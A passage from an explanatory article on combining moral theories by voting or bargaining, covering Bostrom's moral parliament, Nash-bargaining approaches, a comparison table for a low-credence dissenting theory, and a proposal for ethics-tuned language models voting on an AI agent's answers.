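Running five models also costs at least five times as much as running one. Many commercial services require a new request for each vote, with the whole text sent again. For a 500-token answer with a vote on every token, five models would need 2,500 requests, and each model would have to reprocess about 125,000 tokens of earlier text in total.

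Peters presents all of this as a proposal and calls for prototypes. The voting rules would also need adapting, because turning a model's probabilities into approvals loses information about the tokens' relative probabilities.

### Moral theories as voters

A person or an AI system may also be unsure which moral theory is right. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that people in this position imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence (the probability they give to it). The delegates bargain and vote, and the person follows the result. Even a small group of delegates can win the issues most important to their theory by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, someone who gives egoism a credence of 90% and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate part of their income.

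Bostrom added that the delegates should believe an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, even though the option with the most votes always wins. This belief is meant to stop a majority from deciding everything. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021) and also favoured voting in which an option's chance of winning really does equal its vote share.

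In this parliament, a contrarian voter is a theory with low credence that rejects nearly everything the others recommend. Suppose such a theory has a credence of 1%, and all the other theories agree with one another and disagree with it on 100 equally important yes/no decisions.

| Method | Decisions that go the dissenting theory's way |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the highest credence | 0 |
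| Maximin across theories | 50 |
| Phragmén's rule, with votes in proportion to credence | 1 |
| Multiply stakes by credence, if the dissenter's stakes are 1,000 times as high | 100 |

Maximin works especially badly here because contrarian theories are easy to invent. For any theory, there is another that reverses all its verdicts, and few people would give that theory a credence of exactly zero. Maximin could still give it half of all decisions. Multiplying stakes by credence has a different weakness. A very unlikely theory can determine every decision if it implies that the stakes are enormous.

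Bostrom's version gives this dissenter less than its share. Every decision matters equally under every theory, so the dissenter has nothing to trade, and the option with the most votes wins each time. If an option's chance of winning actually equaled its share of the vote, the dissenter would win one decision on average.

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt made the bargaining part precise in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2023), because the parliamentary idea left so much unspecified. They draw on Nash's theory of bargaining. With credences as weights, the solution maximises

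$$\prod_i (U_i - d_i)^{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the credence of theory $i$, $U_i$ is how good the agreement is by that theory's standards, and $d_i$ is how good the outcome would be without an agreement. If every theory gets nothing without an agreement, the dissenter wins one decision in 100. If the majority would simply act alone, it has no reason to concede anything, and the dissenter wins none. With equal weights for the two sides, the dissenter would win 50, just as under maximin.

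Bargaining has an advantage over Phragmén's rule when some decisions matter more than others. If one of the 100 decisions is vital to the dissenting theory but ordinary to the other theories, a bargain can give the dissenting theory that decision. Phragmén's rule might give it a trivial one instead, because approval ballots don't show how much is at stake.

One argument against sharing decisions between moral theories at all is that, if exactly one theory is right, sharing leads to more mistakes on average, as it does for factual questions. With credences of 60% and 40% in two theories that always disagree, following the more likely theory gets an average of 60 out of 100 decisions right, while proportional sharing gets 52. But sharing makes it impossible to get all 100 wrong, which may matter more than a few extra mistakes to someone who fears a moral catastrophe.

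Bostrom, Newberry and Ord, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt offer philosophical arguments, not experiments with AI systems. Peters suggests a practical version, in which language models tuned to different ethical frameworks vote on an AI agent's answers to ethical questions. He hasn't tested it either.

Anyone who builds such a system has to make sure that each model represents its theory faithfully, and then choose the weights. When the weights are credences in theories rather than counts of raters, they depend on somebody's judgement. A developer who dislikes a theory could lower its credence until its share of the decisions rounds down to zero, and the voting rule could not correct that.
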